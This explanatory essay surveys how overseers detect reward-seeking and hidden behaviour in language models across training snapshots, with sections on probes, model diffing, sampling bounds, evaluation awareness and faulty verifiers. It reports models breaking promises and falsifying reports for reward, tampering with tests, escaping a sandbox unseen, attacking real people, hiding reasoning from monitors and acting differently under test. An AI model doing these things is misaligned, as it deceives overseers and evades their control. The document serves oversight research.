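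One reason for the hurry is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that companies increasingly have to investigate real incidents, and often need to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

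Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. That judgement fits the experiments. An investigator can use a tool that only sometimes supplies the right hypothesis, because they can test it, but a monitor that has to stop a model on its own needs to be right nearly every time. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says more broadly that many monitoring techniques are new and researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

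An outside supervisor with read-only access to a model could train a probe or a sparse autoencoder on its recorded activations. She would have to rely on the developer to build a natural language autoencoder, the newest of these tools, because both of its halves start as copies of the model and then have to be trained.

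## What do successive snapshots of a language model show?

With several snapshots from one training run, a supervisor can see how a language model is changing as well as what it does now. Højmark's team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 to study whether training was making it more reward-seeking. All four came from one run meant to improve the model's capabilities, which included no safety training.

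### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

If a model is reward-seeking, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. To change those beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated the new belief as a known fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so a copy couldn't learn the behaviour by imitation. The researchers didn't state the belief in the prompt, because the model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test.

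In a first attempt, each copy learned about only one authority, and the results were misleading. One test model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership must support EU law. Similarly, a model that tries to please users might follow the grader's taste because it assumes users share it.

The final method therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. Each trains on about 9,200 documents, half for each authority. Højmark and colleagues then measure how often each copy uses double quotation marks, and calculate

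$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the rate in the copy that believes the grader prefers double marks, and $p_2$ is the rate in the copy that believes users prefer them. A positive gap means the grader has more influence than the users. The logarithms make common and rare habits comparable. A rise from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, and so does a rise from 98% to 99%.

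To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the test model, which favoured the grader before they trained it, and whose new preference for users was the weakest of the three trained preferences. If they are right, a change in the gap is more informative than whether the gap is positive.

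Two more test models came from Redwood Research, which had trained them to earn reward by tampering with unit tests. When the grader's preference changed between loops and a more compact style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted its use of the compact style toward that preference by 33 percentage points on average. The version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86 points. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, shifted by 2 points before this training and 15 points after it. Redwood had separately formed the impression that Kimi learned to seek reward less strongly than gpt-oss-120b did.

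### The rise over the o3 run

For o3, the researchers compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. They tested every pair in both directions on three coding habits with no right answer, which took 36 fine-tuned copies of each snapshot. Each copy worked through 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest snapshot to the latest, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between the other three authorities changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later snapshots were just more obedient to any authority in the documents. The team also considered whether later snapshots absorbed the documents better, or remembered them more often because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither adequately explained the growth in the grader's gap.

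The rise varied widely between tasks. It was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises, and for some pairs of authorities the gap may have shrunk. The researchers don't know why. These tasks may bring out less reward-seeking, or the copies may not have recalled the invented documents while working on them.

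The most striking results concern honesty. In the promise task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work. To get the necessary permissions, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each snapshot learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

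| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late snapshot already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before the fine-tuning, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. It mostly stopped when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents lowered the early snapshot's rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern, with a small gap for the early snapshot and a large gap for the late one.

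This is good evidence that the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. It is weaker evidence about the hidden reward function, because a model that follows whatever grader it believes it has would behave the same way whether its original grader had rewarded honesty or deceit.

The evidence also comes from a single training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer publishes snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may have failed to detect it. Højmark's team got reliable results only after extensively revising the documents and the training recipe, and they warn that this would make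 a null result on a new model ambiguous.

Random variation in the fine-tuning is probably a smaller concern. Five repeats of one setting on a smaller model gave rates between 82% and 86%, although the repeats shared most of their documents.

The method needs more than read-only access because it fine-tunes copies of the learner, though it leaves the original unchanged. Studying the coding habits alone took 144 fine-tuned models, and OpenAI staff did most of the training. A supervisor who may only observe would have to ask the developer to run the experiment.

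### Comparing what the snapshots write

A read-only supervisor can most easily compare snapshots by reading the model's written reasoning at each one and counting how often it mentions a grader. Two members of the o3 team reported in a post on OpenAI's alignment blog that reasoning of this kind became more common over the same run.

However, the count depends on the tasks. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, such as the request for an odd number when the grader rewards even ones, an early and a late snapshot of o3 both reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and chose actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. A supervisor who saw only these results would have concluded that the snapshots differed little, but the fine-tuned copies showed a large difference between them.

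Reasoning can also become harder to read as training continues. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studies the strange, apparently nonsensical language that some models develop. He proves that this drift can grow without limit under RLVR but not under supervised fine-tuning, and that a developer can't limit it without limiting the expected reward. In his experiments, the drift appeared when models learned kinds of reasoning that the original model couldn't be prompted to produce. If a model mentions the grader less over training, it may therefore be thinking about the grader less, or it may be expressing the same thoughts in words the supervisor doesn't recognise.

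An overseer who can see token probabilities can make a rare change easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) cites work by Aranguri and McGrath that amplifies the difference between two models' predictions to bring out rare undesired behaviour. Suppose the probability of starting an answer with a cheat rises from 0.1% to 1% between two snapshots, an increase of about 2.3 in log-odds. Adding that increase twice more gives a probability of about 51%, so a few samples from the amplified predictions would be enough to reveal the cheat. She doesn't need to know in advance which behaviour to look for. But amplification also magnifies harmless changes, so she would have to check whatever she finds against the real snapshot.

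### Comparing activations

Comparing a model's internals before and after training is known as model diffing. One tool for it is the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can find features present in only one of two models. Minder and colleagues use something simpler. They feed both models the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other:

$$\delta_j = h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}$$

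They do this at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, then average the results for each position $j$. The texts are unrelated to the training, so any topic that shows up in the average must come from how the model changed.

The researchers interpret $\delta_j$ by finding which tokens it makes more likely. They also add it to the model's activations at every token, which exaggerates whatever the training changed. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences, and its $\delta$ made tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" more likely. Another model had been trained on risky financial advice. When the researchers added $\delta$ while the model was writing a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

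The team tested this on 33 models with known training objectives, built from seven base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents, while others gave harmful advice or kept a word secret. An automated investigator based on GPT-5 received the tokens and the exaggerated answers, and could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general objective as investigators that could only send prompts, and more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

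A supervisor with read-only access could use only part of this method. She could record activations, subtract them and apply the model's output layer to the result, but she could not add $\delta$ to a running model, because that is an intervention.

The AuditBench team acknowledged that the traces may be much fainter in an ordinary training run. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, since each model's training examples all shared one theme. Removing the bias made the models worse on their training data but better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Large reinforcement-learning runs cover many kinds of task, so the average difference between two snapshots will probably be harder to interpret. The method might work best just after a developer has added a narrow block of training, which is also when a supervisor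 would most want to know about the change.

#### Following one trait

If the supervisor already suspects a particular trait, she can track it with a persona vector. To build one for flattery, she gives the model the same questions under two instructions, one to flatter and one to be frank. She averages the activations under each instruction and subtracts:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{flattering}} - \bar h_{\text{frank}}$$

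She then gives every snapshot a fixed set of neutral prompts and measures how far its average activation $\bar h$ lies along this direction, which is $\bar h \cdot v / \|v\|$. If $v = (3, 4)$ and the average moves from $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 3)$ between two snapshots, the score rises from 2.2 to 3.6. Computing the score requires only prompts and recorded activations. Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how developers can also use such representations to control a model's character during fine-tuning.

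The comparison is valid only if $v$ means the same thing in both snapshots. Minder and colleagues cite evidence that some behavioural directions stay constant between a base model and its instruction-trained version, but Højmark and colleagues raise the possibility that much longer reinforcement learning could reshape a model's internal concepts. The supervisor can rebuild $v$ at each snapshot and check whether it still points the same way. Even if it does, a rising score is only a reason to test for flattery, because the same direction may also represent ordinary politeness.

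Højmark's team describe how Anthropic has applied related methods to its own reinforcement-learning runs. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, probes showed a difference between the model's representations of tasks that were easy to cheat on and those that were hard to cheat on. This difference grew over training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that it had been using that representation to earn reward. A supervisor with read-only access could have observed the growth but could not have suppressed the representation to test its effect.

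### Forecasting the next snapshot from the weights

Someone with the weights can also ask where training is taking them. According to *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), most of what matters in the change to a weight matrix $W$ fits a simple form:

$$W_t - W_0 \approx c_t\, u v^{\top}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are fixed lists of numbers, and $c_t$ grows roughly linearly during training. A change to a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix could involve 16 million independent numbers, but one of this form needs only about 8,000. Changes of this form accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. The 2026 conference version extended the tests to 13 models and 10 training algorithms.

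The researchers use the pattern to save computing power. They train for a short time, extrapolate the weights and keep more than 96% of the reasoning performance, with a speed-up of up to 2.5 times. A supervisor could use the same calculation to forecast a future snapshot and examine it before training gets there. If the real snapshot departed from the forecast, she would have reason to ask whether the developer had changed the reward or the tasks.

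But these figures measure reasoning performance. A habit such as promise-breaking could depend on the small part of the change that the approximation omits, so the forecast snapshot might solve problems as well as the real one and still behave differently.

### Why a trait spreads between snapshots

Reinforcement learning makes a trait more common if responses that show it tend to score higher than responses that don't. A standard equation from evolutionary biology, the replicator equation, describes the simplest case. If $p$ is the share of responses with the trait, $g$ is the difference in average reward and $k$ sets the speed of learning, then

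$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,g\,p(1-p)$$

The log-odds of the trait therefore rise in a straight line, by $kg$ per step. Suppose $kg = 0.1$ and the trait starts in one response in 10,000. It reaches 1% of responses after about 46 steps, 50% after 92 and 99% after 138. A supervisor who takes 100 samples from each snapshot would probably see no sign of the trait for the first third of this period, and then see it spread to almost every response. If she takes enough samples to detect the trait early and plots log-odds instead of percentages, she can predict this spread.

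*Physics of RL* models reward-seeking with similar dynamics. It divides responses into those that reason about reward and those that rely on task-specific habits, and assumes that the language model gets better at each approach with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it earns more from the start and the task-specific habits don't improve too quickly, or if it starts level and improves faster. If both approaches eventually earn the maximum reward, the difference in reward disappears and the mix stops changing, so a trait that has stopped spreading may still be common.

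With many environments, the outcome depends on how well each approach transfers between them. Working out what the grader rewards can help in almost every environment, whereas a trick for one kind of puzzle is useless elsewhere. In the post's model, adding more varied environments therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, even if it starts out very rare. The post warns against taking the details seriously. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeking model do that task. One commenter thought task-specific motives might be easier to learn than reasoning about reward.

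Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, replace such arguments with measurement. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, expresses the pressures that change a trait's frequency as measurable quantities, and they verified it on a range of models and training pipelines. Such measurements could test whether varied training favours reward-seeking. If it does, and if o3's training was more varied than Olmo's, that difference may partly explain why the effect appeared in o3 and not in Olmo, though the two runs probably differed in many other ways.

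A supervisor who adopts this picture should expect a trait to grow at different rates on different tasks, as the grader's influence did in o3. She should also be careful about inferring from this growth that the grader rewards the trait, because a trait can spread just by accompanying high scores. If a model that writes long answers also happens to check its work, and the grader rewards only correct results, long answers can become more common even though nothing rewards length.

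Traits that earn the same reward can also spread at different speeds. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model's starting point. A habit that is already common appears more often in training and so gets more reinforcement, which is why mild praise at first gained more than flattery in the poem example.

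Training data would help an overseer avoid mistakes about what caused a model to change. Ai2, which develops Olmo, describes how Goodfire used Ai2's published data and code to predict how preference training would change a model's behaviour, and then traced unwanted changes to individual training examples. Someone who sees only the snapshots can measure the same changes after they happen but has to guess which examples or rewards caused them.

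## What can inspections miss?

If a supervisor checks every snapshot for a bad habit and never sees it, the learner may not have the habit. But the supervisor may also have taken too few samples, looked at the wrong times, or watched a learner that behaves differently in tests.

### Rare failures

Suppose the examiner of a language model runs 300 trials to find out whether it cheats, and sees no cheating. If the model cheats in a fraction $p$ of its answers and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, she can rule out any $p$ that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The boundary is where

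$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. After 300 clean trials, the examiner can say the failure rate is below about 1%.

If an inspector finds no cheating in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the model's cheating rate is about 1%. A model that answers ten million questions a day could therefore still cheat on almost 100,000 of them. A single failure among the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering it to one in a million would require about three million clean trials.

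The 95% means that a model that cheats at least 1% of the time has at most about a 5% chance of passing. It isn't the probability that this particular model cheats less than 1% of the time. If a model had 20 bad habits, each showing up in 1% of trials, an examiner who ran 300 trials for each habit would miss one on average.

The trials also have to be independent. Thirty prompts sampled ten times each make 300 trials, but if the model always cheats on some prompts and never on others, the repeats add no information. The examiner then has only 30 useful trials and a bound of about 10% on the cheating rate. An engineer who watches a warehouse robot make 300 moves along one empty aisle has a similar problem, because the moves are so alike.

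When the 300 trials are spread over ten snapshots, the average failure rate across the snapshots is still below about 1%. But any one snapshot has only 30 clean trials, so its failure rate could be as high as 10%.

The bound applies only to the mix of situations the trials came from. Suppose a coding agent cheats half the time when it meets a fault it can't fix, and such faults come up in 1% of its real tasks. It cheats on 0.5% of its real tasks, but an examiner whose test tasks all have solutions could run a million trials without seeing it cheat. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, gives unrepresentative prompts as one reason traditional test results may not match behaviour in real use. Its method takes anonymised conversations with a recently deployed model and simulates how a new model would behave in them. An outside examiner would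 have to get those conversations from the developer.

She doesn't need to copy the real mix if she knows what it is. With 300 clean trials on unfixable faults alone, she could bound their contribution to the overall failure rate at 0.01%. She would need 30,000 clean trials sampled from the agent's ordinary work to get the same bound.

### Lapses between inspections

The examiner can't learn from Monday's snapshot what the learner was doing on Saturday, however many trials she runs. Suppose she inspects every $T$ days, and the learner picks up a fault that lasts $L$ days before further training removes it. She can catch the fault only if an inspection happens during those $L$ days. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any point between inspections, the chance of this is $L/T$, or 1 if $L$ is greater than $T$. Weekly inspections would catch a two-day fault 29% of the time.

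This assumes that the timing of the lapse is unrelated to the timing of the inspections. If a developer starts new training jobs every Friday night and has fixed any faults by Sunday night, a supervisor who comes on Mondays will never see one. If she inspects at a random moment each week instead, her chance of catching a two-day lapse is between 27% and 29%, whenever it starts.

Spreading the same number of trials over more visits can also help. Suppose the lapse makes the learner cheat in 10% of its answers. A weekly inspection of 100 trials would almost certainly reveal the cheating if it fell within the lapse, but the chance of that is only 29%. With 14 trials every day, two inspections fall within the lapse, and their 28 trials have a 95% chance of including some cheating. If the learner cheats in only 1% of its answers, 28 trials are too few to catch it reliably, and the daily schedule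 is only a little better than the weekly one, with a 25% chance of revealing the cheating compared with 18%.

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final snapshot, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the paper's conclusion, but the point about timing is sound. If the developer keeps its old snapshots, an examiner can search them for a lapse afterwards, but that would not undo anything the model had already done inside the company, such as trying to corrupt the model that will replace it, which is one of Apollo's examples of what a misaligned model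 might do.

Developers can also run automated monitors continuously, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one AISI test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

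### A limit on how much has changed

A supervisor with two snapshots can put an upper limit on how much the learner's performance has changed between them, even if she knows nothing about the reward. She needs the total variation distance between the two policies in each state, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. For the robot that went left 56% of the time and later 93%, the distance is 0.37.

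Suppose the distance is at most $\delta$ in every state. Take any score from 0 to 1 for each step, such as whether the robot is carrying a box safely, or the hidden reward if it has that range. Imagine two robots, one following each policy, that start in the same state and choose the same action as often as their policies allow. Each time they are in the same state, they choose different actions with probability at most $\delta$. If they choose the same action, they can move to the same next state.

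Counting the first step as step 0, the chance that the robots have parted by step $t$ is therefore at most $(t+1)\delta$. Their scores on any step differ by at most 1, so their expected scores on step $t$ differ by at most $(t+1)\delta$. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the two policies' expected discounted totals, then

$$|J_1 - J_2| \le \delta \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (t+1)\gamma^t = \frac{\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

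With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the total changes by at most 1. The largest possible total is 10.

A real change can come close to this limit. For example, a robot might score 1 on every step until it falls down a staircase, and 0 from then on. If the earlier snapshot never goes near the stairs and the later one has a 1% chance of falling at every step, the total drops by 0.92.

The bound becomes useless when future rewards count for more. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\delta$, it is 100, the largest possible total. For a language model with no discounting, the expected score of a response of $H$ tokens changes by at most $H\delta$. With 500 tokens and $\delta = 0.001$, an expected score between 0 and 1 could change by 0.5.

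It may also be impossible to check every state. The same argument works if, at each step, $\delta$ limits the average distance over the states the earlier policy reaches, an average the supervisor can estimate from a record of that policy's behaviour. But this version of the argument covers only the environment and starting positions in the record.

The bound doesn't cover the policies between snapshots. Two identical snapshots have a distance of zero, even if the robot drove into shelves during the week between them. To cover that week, the supervisor would need a limit on how fast the policy can change. If no update moves it by more than $\eta$ in any state, and $k$ updates separate two identical snapshots, every policy in between is within $k\eta/2$ of them. For 1,000 updates and $\eta = 0.0001$, that limit is 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total could still have changed by as much as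 5 out of 10 at some point during the week. She would also have to get $\eta$ and $k$ from the developer.

### When behaviour depends on the test

All these calculations assume that the learner behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on signs of a test. Other researchers use the term for a model that can recognise a test, whether or not this changes its behaviour.

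Santos-Grueiro proves a theorem about what tests can establish when agents are evaluation-aware. It compares hypotheses about what an agent is aligned to, each of which determines how the agent would behave in every possible interaction. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The agent's policy may depend on a signal $z$, which is anything it can observe that is correlated with testing.
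3. At least two hypotheses give the same behaviour in all the tested interactions but different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test confined to those interactions can tell the two hypotheses apart. To see why, take a transcript $h$ in which the evaluator sends messages $o_1, \dots, o_t$ and the agent replies with $a_1, \dots, a_t$. Under hypothesis $\theta$, its probability is

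$$P_\theta(h) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(o_i|h_{i-1})\,\pi_\theta(a_i|h_{i-1},o_i,z)\right]$$

where $h_{i-1}$ is the transcript so far and the average is over the signals that occur in tests. The evaluator follows the same protocol whichever hypothesis is true, so her messages have the same probabilities. By the third assumption, the agent's replies do too. Every transcript is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, and so is any score calculated from the transcripts. Repeating the test a million times would not help.

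The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, which would also hold for an agent that can't recognise a test but happens to fail in a situation nobody tried. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that has to cross lava by a bridge. The bridge always has guardrails in the tests, but only half the time afterwards. An agent that steers by the guardrails passes every test and fails when they are missing, without intending to deceive anyone. Evaluation awareness adds a reason to expect the untested behaviour to differ systematically. Santos-Grueiro also shows with a small Llama model that a real language model can have a policy of this kind.

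In the terms of the earlier sections, the signs of a test are part of the state, so the learner still has a single policy. But every state the supervisor can create may contain those signs. Santos-Grueiro suggests that evidence from inside the model could help, though the tools for reading it are also imperfect.

Making tests more realistic also helps. If $R$ records whether the agent is in a test or in ordinary use, each with probability one half, Santos-Grueiro proves that the total variation distance $V$ between its behaviour in the two settings satisfies

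$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

Here $I(Z;R)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the signal reveals about the setting. A signal that is right 55% of the time carries about 0.005 nats of information, so the probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most about 10 percentage points. If the signal is right 80% of the time, the limit is 62 points.

Current models often have a good signal of whether they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. They report the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, where 0.5 is guessing. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. A model that made full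 use of a signal with an AUROC of 0.89 could make some action at least 53 percentage points more likely in tests than in ordinary use. Li and colleagues stress that they measured the ability to recognise tests. Their questions raise the possibility of a test, which a model might not have considered by itself.

In AISI's tests, models considered whether they were being evaluated without being prompted to. 凤凰网科技 reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that some properties that oversight depends on are weakening faster than AISI expected.

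### Suspicion and behaviour

The 96% measures how often the model thought about being in a test, not how often that thought changed its behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests the safety of language models that control robots, one model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct response might be to refuse, but it still poured a hazardous liquid.

Comparing runs with and without suspicion of a test doesn't show whether suspicion changes a model's behaviour either. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the *SayDo* runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. Suspicion may have made it more careful. But the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests, so the danger could have made the model both suspicious and careful.

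A model may also use the suspicion that it is being tested as an excuse for bad behaviour. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real.

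A better way to test whether a model's suspicion of being evaluated affects its behaviour is to change what it believes about the test while keeping the task the same. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI with agents that meet warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to how well it handled them, but telling it an objective for the evaluation did. The correct objective and a false one shifted the results in opposite directions. All six models studied handled such situations worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, so a supervisor relying on the evaluations would have thought the models less safe than they were.

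There is also evidence that a model can behave better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

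Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company uses a judge model to score what interpretability tools find in each audit transcript. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. A supervisor needs to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct her conclusions.

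An overseer can't assume that a model doesn't suspect a test just because it doesn't say so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes that could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of six open-weight models. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of suspicion, and the correlation between the probes' readings and what the models wrote never exceeded 0.19. One possible reason is that the probes partly detected differences in style between benchmark questions and everyday conversation. But a model could also suspect a test in reasoning that it doesn't write down. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra didn't need written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

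Heidari and colleagues also examined the snapshots of Olmo 3. At least a hint of suspicion appeared in 0.9% of the largest version's answers before any fine-tuning and in 6.1% at the end of training. The probe could already separate tests from ordinary prompts in the first of these snapshots. If a late snapshot can recognise tests, a supervisor should therefore not assume that this ability came from the hidden reward, although a reward-seeking model has a reason to use it.

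## What would reading the reward function add?

A reward function gives the same behaviour the same score whether or not anyone is watching, whereas a language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. A supervisor who can read the reward function can also look for faults before training begins, when there is no learner to inspect. She might notice that a warehouse robot's reward function has no penalty for hitting a shelf, and raise the problem before the robot hits one.

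By reading the reward function, she could also answer questions that she could never answer by watching the learner. For example, she could see whether the programmers of the two-state environment had rewarded the learner for being in B or for travelling there. She could then work out what further training would favour if the route to B broke.

With both the reward function and the policy, she can measure how far the learner falls short by subtracting its score from that of the best policy she can find. If a better policy exists, the true shortfall is larger than her figure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to assume that the shortfall was small on average, because their observer couldn't calculate it.

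### A checker that reads two digits

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model against a faulty checker. Each prompt gave the model six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 112212 becomes 121221211221. The right answer has twelve digits, but the checker compared only the last two.

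Anyone who knew the task and read the checker would see the fault at once. If the last two digits are right, the checker accepts all 1,024 ways to fill in the first ten with 1s and 2s, although only one is correct. A supervisor would not need to run the model to write a wrong answer that passes.

The researchers also gave the model an easy way to exploit the fault. Every prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one mistake before them, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model practised on a mixture of correct solutions (30%), copied hints (30%) and answers that the checker would reject (40%). It then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses. These are the results on new prompts, averaged over five training runs:

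| Responses | Before reinforcement learning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted by the checker | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted but wrong | 39.1% | 97.2% |

With fewer rejected answers in the practice mixture, acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. Both models ended up with almost perfect scores on the reward function.

A supervisor who saw only the model's behaviour could spot the wrong answers if she could solve the puzzles herself. But wrong answers don't show that training rewards them, since every learner makes mistakes. She could compare snapshots and see that one kind of wrong answer was spreading while the other was disappearing. That would be a strong clue, but she might conclude that the programmers had rewarded copying the hint.

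The log-ratio formula for language models would mislead her too. Relative to correct answers, accepted errors became about 35 times as common. The formula would therefore give them a much higher reward, when in fact the checker paid the same for both. (It assumes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this training had none.)

#### Why the errors won

Moya and colleagues explain how errors can displace correct answers that earn the same reward. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let $g_H$, $g_G$ and $g_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of accepted errors, correct answers and rejected answers. Each gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make that group more likely. If the learner follows the gradient of the reward exactly, $q$ grows when

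$$(g_H - g_G)\cdot(g_G - g_N) + q\,\|g_H - g_G\|^2 > 0$$

The first term measures whether learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers, and it can be positive or negative. The second term can't be negative, and it grows with $q$ because errors that are already common make up more of the rewarded examples.

Suppose $g_H$ and $g_G$ are equally far from $g_N$. The first term is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|g_H - g_G\|^2$, so once errors make up more than half of the accepted answers, their share grows. In the experiment they started at 56%. The two distances are unlikely to be equal in a real network, but the example shows why a supervisor couldn't have predicted from the checker's code alone which of the acceptable answers would become most common. She would also have needed to know what the model already tended to do.

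#### Knowing what a right answer is

Reading the checker exposes the fault only to someone who knows what the task requires. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of the training, with every response, verdict and gradient, can't reveal whether any accepted answer is wrong, because a checker that was always right could have produced the same record. Even someone who knew there were errors couldn't tell which answers were wrong. No automatic correction based on the record alone could guarantee fewer errors without putting correct answers at risk. A supervisor who reads the tests for a program she doesn't understand is in much the same position.

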